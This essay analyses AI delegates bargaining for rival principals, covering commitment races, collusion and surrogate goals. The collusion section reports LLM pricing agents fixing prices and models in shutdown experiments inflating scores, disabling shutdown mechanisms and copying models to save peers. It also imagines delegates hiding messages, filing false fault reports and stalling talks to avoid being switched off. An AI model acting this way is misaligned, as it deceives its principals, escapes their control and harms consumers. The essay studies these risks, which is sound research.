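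Even if both sides commit to demands that overlap slightly, they don't have to lose everything. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), proposes a penalty that grows with the overlap.

Suppose each side commits to taking 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, then destroys another half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. They start with 50 each, and the first penalty leaves each with 49. Each is now 2 points short, so each destroys another point, which leaves 48. The shortfall has grown, so they destroy a little more, and the process ends when each has 47. Together they lose 6 points instead of all 100.

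Under this rule, every point of overlap destroys three points in total. If both sides demanded 60, the overlap would be 20 and each would end with 20. In the river dispute, A would get about 33 units and B about 17, so they would waste half the water instead of all of it.

The second part of the penalty is meant to discourage large demands. Without it, each side would destroy only what the other took above 49. A side could then demand 70, hoping to meet an opponent that asked for only 30. If the gamble failed, it would still get 49, the most it could have got from that opponent.

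The post had argued that agents have time to think, because each can settle on its own commitment before looking at the other's. The author soon had doubts, because an agent might accidentally imagine its opponent accurately enough for the opponent to influence it. On 13 April 2025, the author put the chance that the approach would work at 75%.

Three days later, the author described a potentially fatal flaw. An agent might do better by yielding to opponents that had committed without knowing it would yield. This would reward agents that commit blindly, so the race could start again, even though yielding seems harmless when the prospect of it can't have encouraged the opponent's commitment. The author still thought the penalty rule could keep a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

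The rule works better for water or money than for war, because a side can destroy a measured amount of water or money. Two states could agree to answer a small overlap with a small attack, but they might be unable to keep the attack small.

Yudkowsky has suggested a gentler method, in which each side responds to disagreement with a series of offers, starting with the deal it considers fair. Each later offer is worse for the side making it and slightly worse for the other side. In one example, the payoffs fall from 100 each to 98 for the side making the offer and 99 for the other. Unless their ideas of fairness are very different, the two sides should meet at a deal that wastes a little but avoids a fight. Neither can gain by starting with a more selfish idea of fairness.

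DiGiovanni agrees that this method would work if both sides adopted it, but an aggressive side might refuse. Suppose B is confident that A will back down to avoid a war. If B adopts the method, A no longer has to fear a war and may demand more, so B does better by refusing. A could promise not to demand more if B adopted it, but to believe the promise, B would have to know what A would have demanded otherwise, which is hard to verify. DiGiovanni's research group is working on safe Pareto improvements partly because these improvements don't require the sides to agree on a fair division.

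### Evidence from language models

No published experiment appears to show language models racing to commit, so the evidence for such races is theoretical. A direct test would let each model choose when to commit and let it learn more by waiting. Existing experiments test only parts of this setup.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes Chicken and a game in which two players each demand a share of 100 tokens and get nothing if the total is too high. The players move simultaneously, so they can't gain by going first. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) includes prompts in which the other party has signed a contract with heavy penalties for changing course. These prompts can test whether a model yields to an opponent who has already committed, but not whether it would rush to commit first. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated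 Contracts* (2026), models make binding commitments, but they make them jointly, by negotiating a contract.

In Payne's simulated nuclear crises, GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly about commitment in 62% of its games, Gemini in 71% and Claude in 85%. Gemini most often cited the advantage of seeming irrational, but its erratic behaviour created distrust and worked less well than Claude's approach. The rules gave the models no way to rule out backing down, so they could only try to look committed.

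Two delegates may also clash because they disagree about what counts as a commitment. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had three leading models make a private plan, announce an action and then act, over ten rounds of six games. Some models treated announcements as binding and others treated them as cheap talk. The resulting differences in payoffs appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. So if A's delegate announces a final position and means it, B's delegate might take it for cheap talk and hold firm.

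The Center on Long-Term Risk may produce more direct evidence. In April 2026, DiGiovanni described plans to test whether current models endorse irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives.

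## Collusion between delegates

Delegates can cooperate in ways that harm a principal or a third party entitled to protection. This differs from a commitment race, which does harm because the delegates can't agree.

### Price fixing, conspiracy and favouritism

In price fixing, the delegates help both principals at someone else's expense. Suppose two companies, one from state A and one from state B, are the only ones selling water pumps to country C. If their delegates keep prices high, both companies earn more and C's farmers pay more for pumps. Each delegate is serving its own company faithfully, so neither company has much reason to object.

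In a conspiracy, the delegates share an aim that neither principal has. For example, the delegates of A and B might drag out peace talks because both governments plan to switch them off when the talks end. Each could tell its government that the other side was being difficult.

Favouritism between delegates helps one principal at the other's expense. Principal A's delegate might accept 50 when it could have got 60, because principal B's delegate runs on the same model and A's delegate favours its copy. A biased developer could cause the same loss, but here nobody has planned it.

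A settlement that both principals would approve is not collusion, as long as it doesn't harm a third party entitled to protection. For example, if two copies of one model both kept the deal in the rearming game, both governments would probably approve even after reading everything the delegates had written to each other. If reading those messages would change a government's mind, the delegates may well have colluded.

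### How repeated play keeps prices high

Sellers can keep prices high without making an agreement. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, built a market for four AI sellers that shows why. Each unit costs 1 to make. If all four charge the monopoly price of about 2.05, each earns 0.20 per round. If one cuts its price to 1.50, it earns 0.34 in that round. But if the others respond by dropping to the competitive price of 1.33, at which no seller can gain by changing its own price alone, every seller earns 0.08 per round from then on.

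A seller that undercuts the others therefore gains 0.14 once and loses 0.12 in every later round. If *d* is the chance of another round after each one, a seller can expect *d*/(1 − *d*) later rounds. Keeping the high price pays if

0.12 × *d*/(1 − *d*) ≥ 0.14,

which is true when *d* is at least 54%. The sellers never have to communicate, because each only has to expect the others to retaliate. Economists call this tacit collusion. Competition law generally requires an agreement, so it may not apply.

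If the others took two rounds to notice the lower price, the undercutter would collect its gain twice, and *d* would have to be at least 73%. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used a similar model in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* to predict when collusion should weaken. One case is a market where one seller cares less about the future and so has more to gain by undercutting. Another is a market where one seller's data is too poor to detect price cuts reliably, so it can't credibly threaten to punish them.

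This mechanism matters more for companies that trade every day than for two states negotiating a single treaty, because it depends on later rounds.

### Language models setting prices

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Each copy was given both firms' past prices and its own sales and profit, and wrote notes for its next turn. It wasn't told how demand depended on price or that its competitor was a computer program, and it couldn't send messages. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention cooperating.

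The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. One set included a warning against actions that undermine profitability, and the other included a reminder that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Prices ended above the competitive level of 1.47 with both sets. Agents given the reminder charged 1.69 on average. Agents given the warning charged more, sometimes exceeding the monopoly price of 1.92, and their profits came close to the monopoly level.

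To test whether trying to avoid a price war helped keep prices up, the researchers rewound the runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose its price again. Across 3,024 replays, prices rose by an average of 0.039, about 5% of a monopolist's markup. When the replacement sentence was about undercutting, prices fell by almost the same amount. Both replacements erased the agent's other notes, so the erasure alone can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

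In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, and the firms earned about 43% of the extra profit a monopoly would have brought. Asking a model about its intentions is a poor check for collusion, since ChatGPT told the researchers it would not lead a seller to collude.

Collusion may be easier when delegates can talk. Fish and colleagues mention a test by the company Andon Labs in which models could communicate and did so to collude. Delegates might also hide messages to each other in ordinary text, so an innocent-looking transcript doesn't rule out collusion.

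There is some evidence from real markets, though it concerns pricing software in general. Lee reports that Assad and colleagues found that profit margins at German petrol stations rose after both competitors in a local market adopted such software, but not when only one did.

### Written bans and enforced penalties

The simplest remedy is to tell delegates not to collude. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a repeated market where two firms decide how much of two products to make. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) had already found that language models divide this kind of market between them, with each firm dominating one product.

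Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used three models, each playing against a copy of itself and against each of the others. They ran 90 markets with no rule against collusion, 90 with a ban in the prompt, and 90 with enforced penalties. They scored each market from 0 to 4 based on how far the firms' specialisation and each product's dependence on one firm exceeded the levels expected under competition.

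| | No rule | Written ban | Enforced penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Severe collusion (4)** | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| **Strong or severe collusion (3–4)** | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| **Average score** | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

The ban lowered the average score from 3.20 to 2.40 when copies of Grok-4 Fast played each other, but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 when copies of GPT-5 Mini did.

To enforce the penalties, a separate program monitored the public market data. It could warn a firm, fine it between 35% and 100% of a round's profit, or suspend it. The researchers reasoned that to deter collusion, the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size must at least equal the gain from colluding. In Lee's market, a seller gains 0.12 per round from collusion. If a regulator caught the seller in 40% of rounds, the fine would have to be at least 0.30, which is more than the seller earns in a round.

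The penalties may have had less effect than the table suggests. The program punished some of the same patterns that the researchers used to measure collusion, so the firms may partly have learned to avoid those patterns. Total profits also fell by 16%, but the fines may account for some of that drop.

Other experiments with written instructions give conflicting results. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment by Fish and colleagues with DeepSeek-V3.1 and measured how far prices rose from the competitive level (0) towards the monopoly level (1). The average was 0.57 with the instructions that stressed profitability. A warning that someone was monitoring the market lowered it to 0.24, but prices stayed above the competitive level in six of seven runs. Penalties that grew with the overcharge lowered it to 0.08, even though the agents did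 not know the penalty rule and saw only their lower profits.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that an instruction to avoid collusion led a small DeepSeek model to raise its average price from 1.67 to 1.90 and lowered its profits, leaving both customers and firms worse off.

The best evidence that written bans work comes from Keppo and colleagues. Two GPT-5-mini sellers that gave weight to future profits charged 57% more than the competitive price. When the researchers told them to avoid collusion, they charged 29% below it and made almost no profit. The ban may have worked here but failed with GPT-5-mini in the two-product market because a seller can easily obey it by cutting its price, while it is less obvious how to avoid dividing a market. But the study had only five runs per condition, so a company would need to test a ban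 on its own model in its own market.

Penalties work only if someone has power over both sides. Country C could fine the two pump companies for what they do in its market, even if A and B refused to help, but nobody could reliably fine states A and B for dividing up a neighbour's land.

### Favour towards copies and other AIs

Experiments on shutdown provide the clearest sign that models may favour other AIs. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, all eight models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, acted against their users' goals to protect another model. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that some inflated the scores of weak models to save them from shutdown, while others disabled the shutdown mechanism or copied a model to another server. Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the magazine that the prompt did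 not mention protecting other models.

In a war, if A ordered its delegate to disable B's, the delegate might only pretend to do so. A second AI that A used to monitor the delegate might also help hide this. Hammond and colleagues list collusion as a risk for safety schemes that set one AI against another. However, a model that saves another from deletion won't necessarily give it a better price in a negotiation.

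A delegate can favour a copy of itself only if it believes it is facing one. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), models generally failed to recognise their own writing and often assumed that good writing came from GPT, Claude or Gemini. But B's delegate could claim to be a copy of A's, whether or not that was true. If models did favour their copies, a hostile state would have good reason to make that claim.

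Other experiments show that models treat their copies differently, but don't show that they treat them better. In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025), 21 of 28 models expected AI opponents to be more rational than human ones, and expected slightly more rationality from opponents described as like themselves. A delegate with this belief might bargain more carefully against a copy, rather than more generously. Lee also cites Papachristou and Yuan's finding that language models forming networks prefer to connect with similar models.

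None of this evidence comes from bargaining. The closest comes from the two-product market, where Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found no sign that copies colluded more than mixed pairs. With no rule in place, pairs of copies had an average score of about 2.98 and mixed pairs about 3.22. A direct test would give a delegate the same series of offers several times, each time telling it that they came from a different source: a copy, a different model or a person. If it conceded more to the supposed copy, that would be evidence of favouritism.

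### Whether hostility prevents collusion

Delegates negotiating for enemies seem unlikely to collude. They may come from separate developers, their training may teach them to beat each other, and each has reason to suspect the other.

Ill will makes price fixing harder. Suppose a seller in Lee's market counts half of its average rival's losses as its own gain. Undercutting costs the average rival 0.12, so the seller's immediate benefit rises from 0.14 to 0.20. The price war that follows also hurts the rivals, so the seller's net loss from it falls from 0.12 to 0.06 per round. The high price then lasts only if the chance of another round is at least 77%, up from 54%. If the seller counted its average rival's losses in full, they would cancel out its own losses in a price war, and it would always undercut.

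But a delegate doesn't automatically share its principal's ill will. If a company hates its foreign rival but tells its delegate only to maximise profit, the 54% threshold still applies. The sellers in the pricing experiments had similar instructions, so the experiments don't show how models trained to harm each other would behave.

The main experiments by Keppo and colleagues show that some differences between sellers weaken collusion. Two copies of a DeepSeek-R1 model that took future profits into account charged 22% more than the competitive price. This markup fell to 10% when one seller considered only immediate profit, and to 7% when one had no access to its rival's past prices. When a DeepSeek-R1 seller faced a simpler program that learns by trial and error, the markup was between 2% and 8%. Hostile states that keep their data secret and build their own systems could unintentionally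 create similar differences.

Using models from separate developers offers less protection. Lee tested 11 combinations of cheap models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, with 20 runs of 200 periods each. The table shows the share of a monopoly's extra profit that the sellers captured in some of these markets.

| Sellers | Share of extra monopoly profit |
|---|---|
| **Four Claude** | 79% |
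| **Four Gemini** | 72% |
| **Two Gemini, two Claude** | 92% |
| **Four DeepSeek** | 24% |
| **Two Gemini, two DeepSeek** | 73% |
| **One from each developer** | 2% |

Mixed markets captured an average of 31% across all the combinations, compared with 40% for single-model markets, but this difference could be due to chance. Only the market with models from all four developers was clearly less collusive than the average single-model market. The results for particular pairs are weaker evidence, and more capable models might behave differently.

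Shared habits can have the same effect as an agreement. All 220 Gemini sellers opened at a price of 3.00 and all 220 Claude sellers at 2.50. Both models cut their prices at first, but after about 30 periods they usually ignored a rival's new price cut, so prices stayed where they had settled. These habits can also hurt the principals. In 4 of the 20 markets with only Gemini sellers, the agents kept the price at 3.00 and described this as stable cooperation, although the price was so far above the monopoly price that each firm earned less than half the profit it would have made under competition.

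A hostile company could exploit such a habit. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, DeepSeek charged about six cents less on average and earned more, while Gemini rarely retaliated. A company using Gemini would have helped keep prices high mostly for its rival's benefit.

Rival principals may have similar delegates because only a few companies make leading models and train them on much of the same public text. Even very different delegates can cooperate against a third party if both principals want them to. In August 1939, for example, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, though ideological enemies, secretly agreed to divide Poland.

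Hostility may even make a conspiracy easier to hide. If the two delegates drag out the peace talks, each government will readily believe that the other is being stubborn. Friendly governments would be more likely to talk to each other and discover that neither government had caused the delay.

### Two delegates that refuse to escalate

Suppose A and B each order their delegate to launch a missile strike after a border clash. Both delegates think their governments have misread the situation. They contact each other, agree not to launch, and each report a technical fault. The crisis passes and the states settle at 60–40, which leaves each 20 better off than war would have.

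Whether the delegates harmed their principals depends partly on what the governments wanted. If both governments would have rejected the war on reflection, it would have been an unendorsed conflict, and preventing it served them. If A's leader wanted the war for its own sake, A's delegate acted against its principal, though A's citizens benefited. Either way, both governments now believe something false about their own weapons, and neither knows that its delegate will disobey orders.

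The pact is also dangerous for whoever keeps it, because an unanswered strike wins most of the territory. Each cell in the table below gives A's payoff, then B's.

| | B's delegate refuses | B's delegate launches |
|---|---|---|
| **A's delegate refuses** | 60, 40 | 10, 60 |
| **A's delegate launches** | 80, 5 | 40, 20 |

This is another Prisoner's Dilemma. If A's delegate keeps the pact and B's breaks it, A gets 10, which is 30 less than if both strike. B's government could even order its delegate to propose the pact and then strike. A delegate open to secret peace pacts therefore gives an enemy a new way to attack.

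If B knows that A's delegate will refuse to strike, A's threats also become less believable. Suppose A loses 10 in every dispute as a result, but avoids a loss of 20 whenever the delegate refuses a mistaken order. A then gains from having such a delegate only if its government would give a mistaken order in more than half of all disputes. If the war were nuclear and refusing avoided a loss of 1,000, one mistaken order in a hundred disputes would be enough to offset the loss from weaker threats. The case for disobedience is therefore much stronger when the order could lead to a catastrophe.

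A's delegate could also refuse openly, telling its government that it won't launch and why, without contacting B's delegate. This isn't collusion, because the delegates don't cooperate, and it leaves A's government with accurate information. But a determined government can order an officer to launch instead, while a secret pact might have prevented the strike.

The secret pact is collusion if either government really wanted to strike. If neither did on reflection, the pact may have harmed nobody, but the delegates still communicated secretly and filed false reports. A government that discovered this would see the same evidence that a hostile conspiracy would leave, and would have good reason to replace its delegate even if it was glad to have avoided the war. Human commanders reacted similarly after British and German soldiers on parts of the Western Front stopped fighting without permission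 at Christmas 1914, taking steps to prevent it from happening again.

Current models may be more likely to carry out a bad order than to conspire against it, since the AI players in League and Dawson's wargames escalated when their orders pushed them to. The shutdown experiments suggest that this obedience has limits, at least when another model faces shutdown.

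## Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements

Two delegates that secretly refuse to strike may prevent a war, but their governments lose control of them. Principals could instead limit the damage by agreeing in advance to change how their delegates bargain. One way is to give a delegate a surrogate goal, an extra goal that leads opponents to threaten something the principal doesn't care about.

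According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work there in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post the following year. Yudkowsky independently considered something similar.

### From hostile advertising to burnt money

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea with two business rivals. Alice wants Bob to leave a local market. She tells his AI delegate that she will spend $100 on negative advertising about his business unless he leaves. Bob has told the delegate to consider it just as bad for Alice to burn $100 as to spend it on the adverts. Alice can therefore threaten to burn the money instead.

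Suppose the market is worth $200 to each of them, the adverts would do Bob $500 of damage, and the delegate gives in to 40% of threats of either kind. Alice carries out her threat whenever the delegate refuses.

| | Alice threatens to advertise | Alice threatens to burn money |
|---|---|---|
| **Delegate gives in (40%)** | Alice +200, Bob −200 | Alice +200, Bob −200 |
| **Delegate refuses (60%)** | Alice −100, Bob −500 | Alice −100, Bob 0 |
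| **Average** | Alice +20, Bob −380 | Alice +20, Bob −80 |

Alice keeps her leverage because the new threat is as easy for her to carry out and as likely to work. Bob can still lose the market, but refusing no longer harms him. A surrogate goal removes only the harm from threats that someone carries out. It does not prevent the loss of resources through extortion, as *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (Baumann, 2017) points out.

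Bob could instead commit his delegate to refuse every threat, but that would leave Alice worse off, and she might already have committed to carrying hers out. He could also pay her not to threaten him, but unlike a surrogate goal, this would require him to estimate how much she expected to gain from the threat.

With these figures, Alice has no reason to prefer burning money to advertising. Bob can give her a reason by making the delegate slightly less willing to give in to threats to advertise. However, if Alice doesn't understand the surrogate goal and threatens to advertise anyway, the delegate will refuse more often, so Bob will suffer the damage more often.

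### Giving a language model a surrogate goal

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could treat the two kinds of threat alike. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected by hand. In one scenario, a fraudulent company presses a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its online directory. In one version the company threatens to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant, and in another it threatens to burn its own money. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. The model could only give in or refuse, and it answered each version 20 times.

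The simplest of the four methods was to explain surrogate goals in a prompt and tell the model to adopt one. In another, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 69 scenarios to respond to threats to burn money as it would to ordinary threats, then tested it on the other 32.

The third method, three-step scaffolding, used a program that called the model in three separate conversations:

1. The model decides whether the scenario contains a threat to burn money.
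2. If it does, the model rewrites it as the ordinary threat it replaces.
3. The model responds to the rewritten threat.

The last conversation contains nothing about surrogate goals. This matters because a model may be less likely to give in if its context shows that the threat is harmless. The fourth method uses the same three steps, but with a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

Fine-tuning came closest to making the model treat both kinds of threat alike, and three-step scaffolding was a close second. These two methods and scaffolding with fine-tuned rewriting all did much better than the simple prompt.

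The ranking changed when the researchers looked for side effects. They wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was threatening to burn it, such as a bush fire approaching a house full of cash. A model with a surrogate goal should behave in these scenarios as it would without one, because Bob wants the goal to affect only how his delegate responds to threats. The table shows roughly how much each method changed the model's choices.

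| Method | Change in choices |
|---|---|
| **Three-step scaffolding** | 1–5 percentage points |
| **Simple prompt, with step-by-step reasoning** | Just over 5 points |
| **Fine-tuning** | About 9 points |
| **Simple prompt, without reasoning** | More than 10 points |

The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus do worse on general ability tests, apparently because it refused more questions. With scaffolding, GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite threats so often that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable answers.

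Some of the difficulties had little to do with surrogate goals. In early trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, while others never gave in. The researchers had to write prompts that corrected both tendencies before they could test the methods. Some models also took "burning money" figuratively, to mean wasting it.

The models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus) date from 2023 and 2024. Current models follow complicated instructions much better, so a simple prompt may now be enough. A better model might also detect more quickly that nobody would get hurt, which would make the separate conversations more useful.

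The experiment tested only the victim's side, so it doesn't show whether a threatener would switch to burning money. Real threats also allow more than two responses. Bob could answer hostile adverts with adverts of his own, but it isn't clear what response to burning money would be equivalent. In a war, the threatened attack might draw in an ally that has no reason to react to burning money.

### A desert with oil under it

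A surrogate goal is an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change to the rules of an interaction that leaves every side at least as well off no matter how the interaction would otherwise have gone. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) develops the theory for principals who don't know how their delegates will play and won't assign probabilities to it. New instructions to the delegates must be certain to give every principal a result at least as good as the old instructions would have.

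The requirement is strict because rivals often disagree about what would happen without a deal. If two states each expect the other to back down, neither will accept a compromise. They can accept a safe Pareto improvement without agreeing on who would back down.

In the paper's main example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert. Each chooses whether to demand it and whether to have an army. Having an army is better whatever the other country does, because an armed country can invade an unarmed one. So both arm, and if both also demand the desert, they fight.

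The governments can avoid this war by jointly instructing their delegates to leave the armies at home and to act as if conflicting demands without armies were as bad as war. Each government makes its instructions conditional on the other's, since otherwise one could send its army against an unarmed neighbour.

| | With armies | Without armies, as the delegates score it | Without armies, in reality |
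|---|---|---|---|
| **Both demand** | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| **One demands** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Both refrain** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The delegates face the same choices and scores as before. If they would have gone to war, they now make rival demands that harm nobody. Every other result stays the same.

Disarming without changing the delegates' goals would not be safe. Each delegate would then demand the desert whatever the other did, so each country would get 1. A country that would otherwise have got 2 by making its rival back down would be worse off.

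The argument makes two assumptions about the delegates. First, they never choose a strictly dominated action, meaning one that is worse than some other action whatever the opponent does, and removing such an action doesn't change how they play. The options without armies therefore don't matter in the original game. Second, they play two games the same way if the games have the same structure. Two games have the same structure if one can be turned into the other by renaming the actions and changing the scale of each side's payoffs, much like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

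The second assumption is doubtful for language models. In Touchent's nuclear scenarios, changing the language of the prompt changed a model's choice, though the game stayed the same. Three-step scaffolding avoids much of this problem, because the model answers the original threat and a program applies the answer to the new one.

The territorial dispute between A and B has a similar remedy. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) mentions replacing a war with a lottery that gives each state the territory with the probability that it would have won. As in Powell's example, both states would prefer this to war, but the delegates would still have to bargain as if failing to agree meant war. Otherwise neither would accept less than the lottery offered, and the bargaining range would shrink to a single division, 60–40.

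### Token games and side payments

A government may find it hard to prove that it has changed its delegate's goals. A token game avoids this problem. The two sides first promise what they will actually do after each possible result of the game, then play it using words that have no effect of their own.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates this with a version of Chicken in which only the second player, here called B, can also concede. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's.

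| | B dares | B swerves | B concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **A swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

B would never concede, because swerving is better for B whatever A does. But conceding produces a total payoff of 8, and no other outcome produces more than 6. The two sides can use the extra 2 if A promises to share it. Each side writes down "dare" or "swerve", and they reveal their choices at the same time.

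| What they write | What they then do | New payoffs | Old payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A "dare", B "swerve"** | B concedes and A pays B 3 | 5, 3 | 5, 1 |
| **A "swerve", B "dare"** | B concedes and A pays B 5 | 3, 5 | 1, 5 |
| **Both "swerve"** | B concedes and A pays B 4 | 4, 4 | 3, 3 |
| **Both "dare"** | They draw lots, with a 5/12 chance of a crash and otherwise both swerve | −2, −2 | −9, −9 |

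Each old payoff *v* has become 0.5*v* + 2.5. This halves the differences between payoffs, so each side has the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. No result is worse for either side, and each side's average payoff from a crash is 7 higher.

The two sides can't eliminate the crash. If both sides wrote "dare" and got a peaceful 4 each, both would always write "dare", and a side that had expected to win 5 would refuse to take part. They can also shrink the differences between payoffs only so far. The winner's 5 must not fall and the total can't exceed 8, so the loser's 1 can rise to 3 at most. If the same formula applies to both sides, these limits mean the crash payoff can be no better than −2.

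Side payments can help even when nobody has a useless option like conceding. Suppose B can't concede, but A gets 6 instead of 5 when A dares and B swerves. The best token game then changes each of A's payoffs *v* to 0.8*v* + 1.2 and leaves B's unchanged. A's payoff from a crash rises from −9 to −6, but B gains nothing, so it has no particular reason to agree without a side payment.

To see how often such agreements exist, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 350,000 two-player games with random payoffs and three to nine actions per player.

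| Type of agreement | Games with a safe improvement |
|---|---|
| **Change the delegates' goals** | 6.4% |
| **Agree on one fixed outcome** | 7.5% |
| **Token game** | 9.0% |
| **Token game in which sides can destroy some of their own payoff** | 10.6% |
| **Token game with side payments** | 46.3% |

Side payments make a large difference, but in 71% of the games where they helped, only one player could gain. The figures are weak evidence of how often real disputes would allow an improvement, since wars and trade disputes don't have random payoffs. The model also assumes that the players can transfer any amount without loss. A state can pay for territory with money, but it may have no acceptable way to pay for a holy site.

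The two sides can also make a contract with an outside investor. In ordinary Chicken with the payoffs above, every result except a crash has a total of 6. The players could promise never to crash, and to pay the investor 24 between them if both write "dare". That would leave each with −9, the same as a crash. An investor who expects this to happen one time in 36 would pay up to 2/3 for the contract, and the players would share that money whatever they later wrote. This avoids crashes, but the investor needs a way to collect the 24 from players who may refuse to pay.

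### Promises that others can check afterwards

In the earlier paper *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) studied commitments that observers can verify by watching what the players do. If a state promises to keep its navy in port, its rival can see whether the ships leave. It is much harder to see whether a delegate really dislikes the burning of money. If people make the decision themselves, observers probably can't see into their minds well enough to check. Token games also let governments play for themselves, with no delegate to inspect.

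The paper's example is a seaway that melting ice has opened between two countries. By default, each country claims only the disputed part, either by sending its navy or by making an announcement. If both send their navies, they go to war and each gets −10. If one sends its navy and the other makes an announcement, the first gets 5 and the second gets 0. If both make announcements, they share control and each gets 2.

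The countries could do better by letting one of them take the whole seaway, which would be worth 8 to the winner and −1 to the loser. In the token game, if one country writes "navy" and the other writes "announcement", a lottery gives the whole seaway to the first with probability 2/3 and to the second with probability 1/3. On average the first gets 5, as before, and the second gets 2 instead of 0. If both write "announcement", the outcome becomes worth 3.2 to each.

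These payoffs follow the formula 0.6*v* + 2, which would make the outcome with two navies worth −4 to each side. The paper's table lists −5.5, but an even chance of war or joint control would give −4. Both figures are better than −10.

A public source of random numbers would let everyone check the lottery, and they could tell from ships and treaties whether the countries obeyed it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that courts or the loss of reputation could enforce such promises. Hostile principals have no court, and detecting a violation afterward doesn't return a seaway that one side has already seized. Powell's point about lotteries also applies, because the loser may do better by fighting than by accepting the draw.

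Carrying out the bad result is also a problem, because a government would have to start a war because of a random number. If neither country believed that the other would do so, both could safely write "navy" and the arrangement would collapse. A financial penalty would be more believable. Each country could deposit money worth 6 with a neutral bank and lose it if both wrote "navy". With joint control worth 2, each would again end up with −4, but without anyone dying.

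### If the opponent doubts the surrogate goal

Bob has an obvious reason to cheat. He could tell Alice that his delegate hates to see money burned, while secretly telling the delegate to ignore threats to burn it.

Suppose Alice thinks there is a 10% chance that the surrogate goal is fake. She now expects that a threat to burn money will work only 36% of the time, which lowers her average gain from 20 to 8. She will therefore go back to threatening hostile adverts.

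DiGiovanni proposes compensating the threatener for this risk by giving threats against the surrogate goal slightly more weight than equally costly threats against the real one. If Bob's delegate gave in to about 44% of threats to burn money, Alice would again expect a 40% success rate. Bob would lose about 89 on average, compared with 380 if she threatened to advertise. The adverts would hurt Bob so much that he still gains after compensating Alice for some distrust, but a deeply suspicious opponent would need much larger concessions.

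### More threats and higher demands

Surrogate goals could also make threats more common. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) considers a threatener who privately knows how much it would lose by carrying out each kind of threat, including from damage to its reputation and the reactions of third parties. This private knowledge makes it hard to attract threats to the surrogate goal without making threats more profitable.

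Suppose there is a 50% chance that Alice's customers would punish her for smearing a rival, which would cost her another $50. Only she knows whether they would. If they would, threatening to run smear ads loses her $10 on average, so she doesn't threaten Bob. But they wouldn't punish her for burning her own money, so once Bob's delegate has a surrogate goal, she can gain $20 on average by threatening to burn $100.

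If Bob told the delegate to give in only when she threatens to burn $150, and her customers wouldn't mind the adverts, she would threaten to advertise instead, because that costs her only $100. With the threshold at $100, Bob faces twice as many threats as he would without a surrogate goal, but his average loss drops from 190 to 80. If the adverts would do only $100 of damage, the surrogate goal would raise his average loss from 70 to 80. In this example, Bob benefits only if the adverts would do damage worth more than two thirds of what the market is worth to him. Surrogate goals are therefore most useful against threats that would do far more harm than giving in, such as a nuclear threat over a minor border change.

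An opponent may also demand more when failure would hurt it less, just as a fully insured driver may take more risks. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's April 2026 research agenda, DiGiovanni suggests that states will accept a safe Pareto improvement only if taking part doesn't encourage the other side to raise its demands. One possible rule requires a side to demand the same amount whether or not its opponent takes part. A stricter rule requires it to demand what it would have demanded if it had known from the start that the opponent would not take part.

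For example, suppose A demands 60% of a disputed resource from everyone, but only because it expects most opponents to accept a harmless substitute for war. If A had known that B would refuse the substitute, it would have demanded 50%. A satisfies the first rule but not the stricter one, and its higher demand makes a real war with B more likely.

A may solve part of this problem by giving its delegate the surrogate goal before any demands are set. The delegate then chooses the demands while caring about the threats they may provoke. If A instead fixes the demands first, knowing that any threat will be harmless to it, A has no reason to keep the demands low.

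### Principals who refuse

Even if an arrangement benefits everyone, a principal may not want to take part. A government with a surrogate goal might have to explain to voters why it gave up a province to stop an enemy from burning its own money. It would be tempted to overrule the delegate at that moment, and an opponent that expected this would go back to threatening cities.

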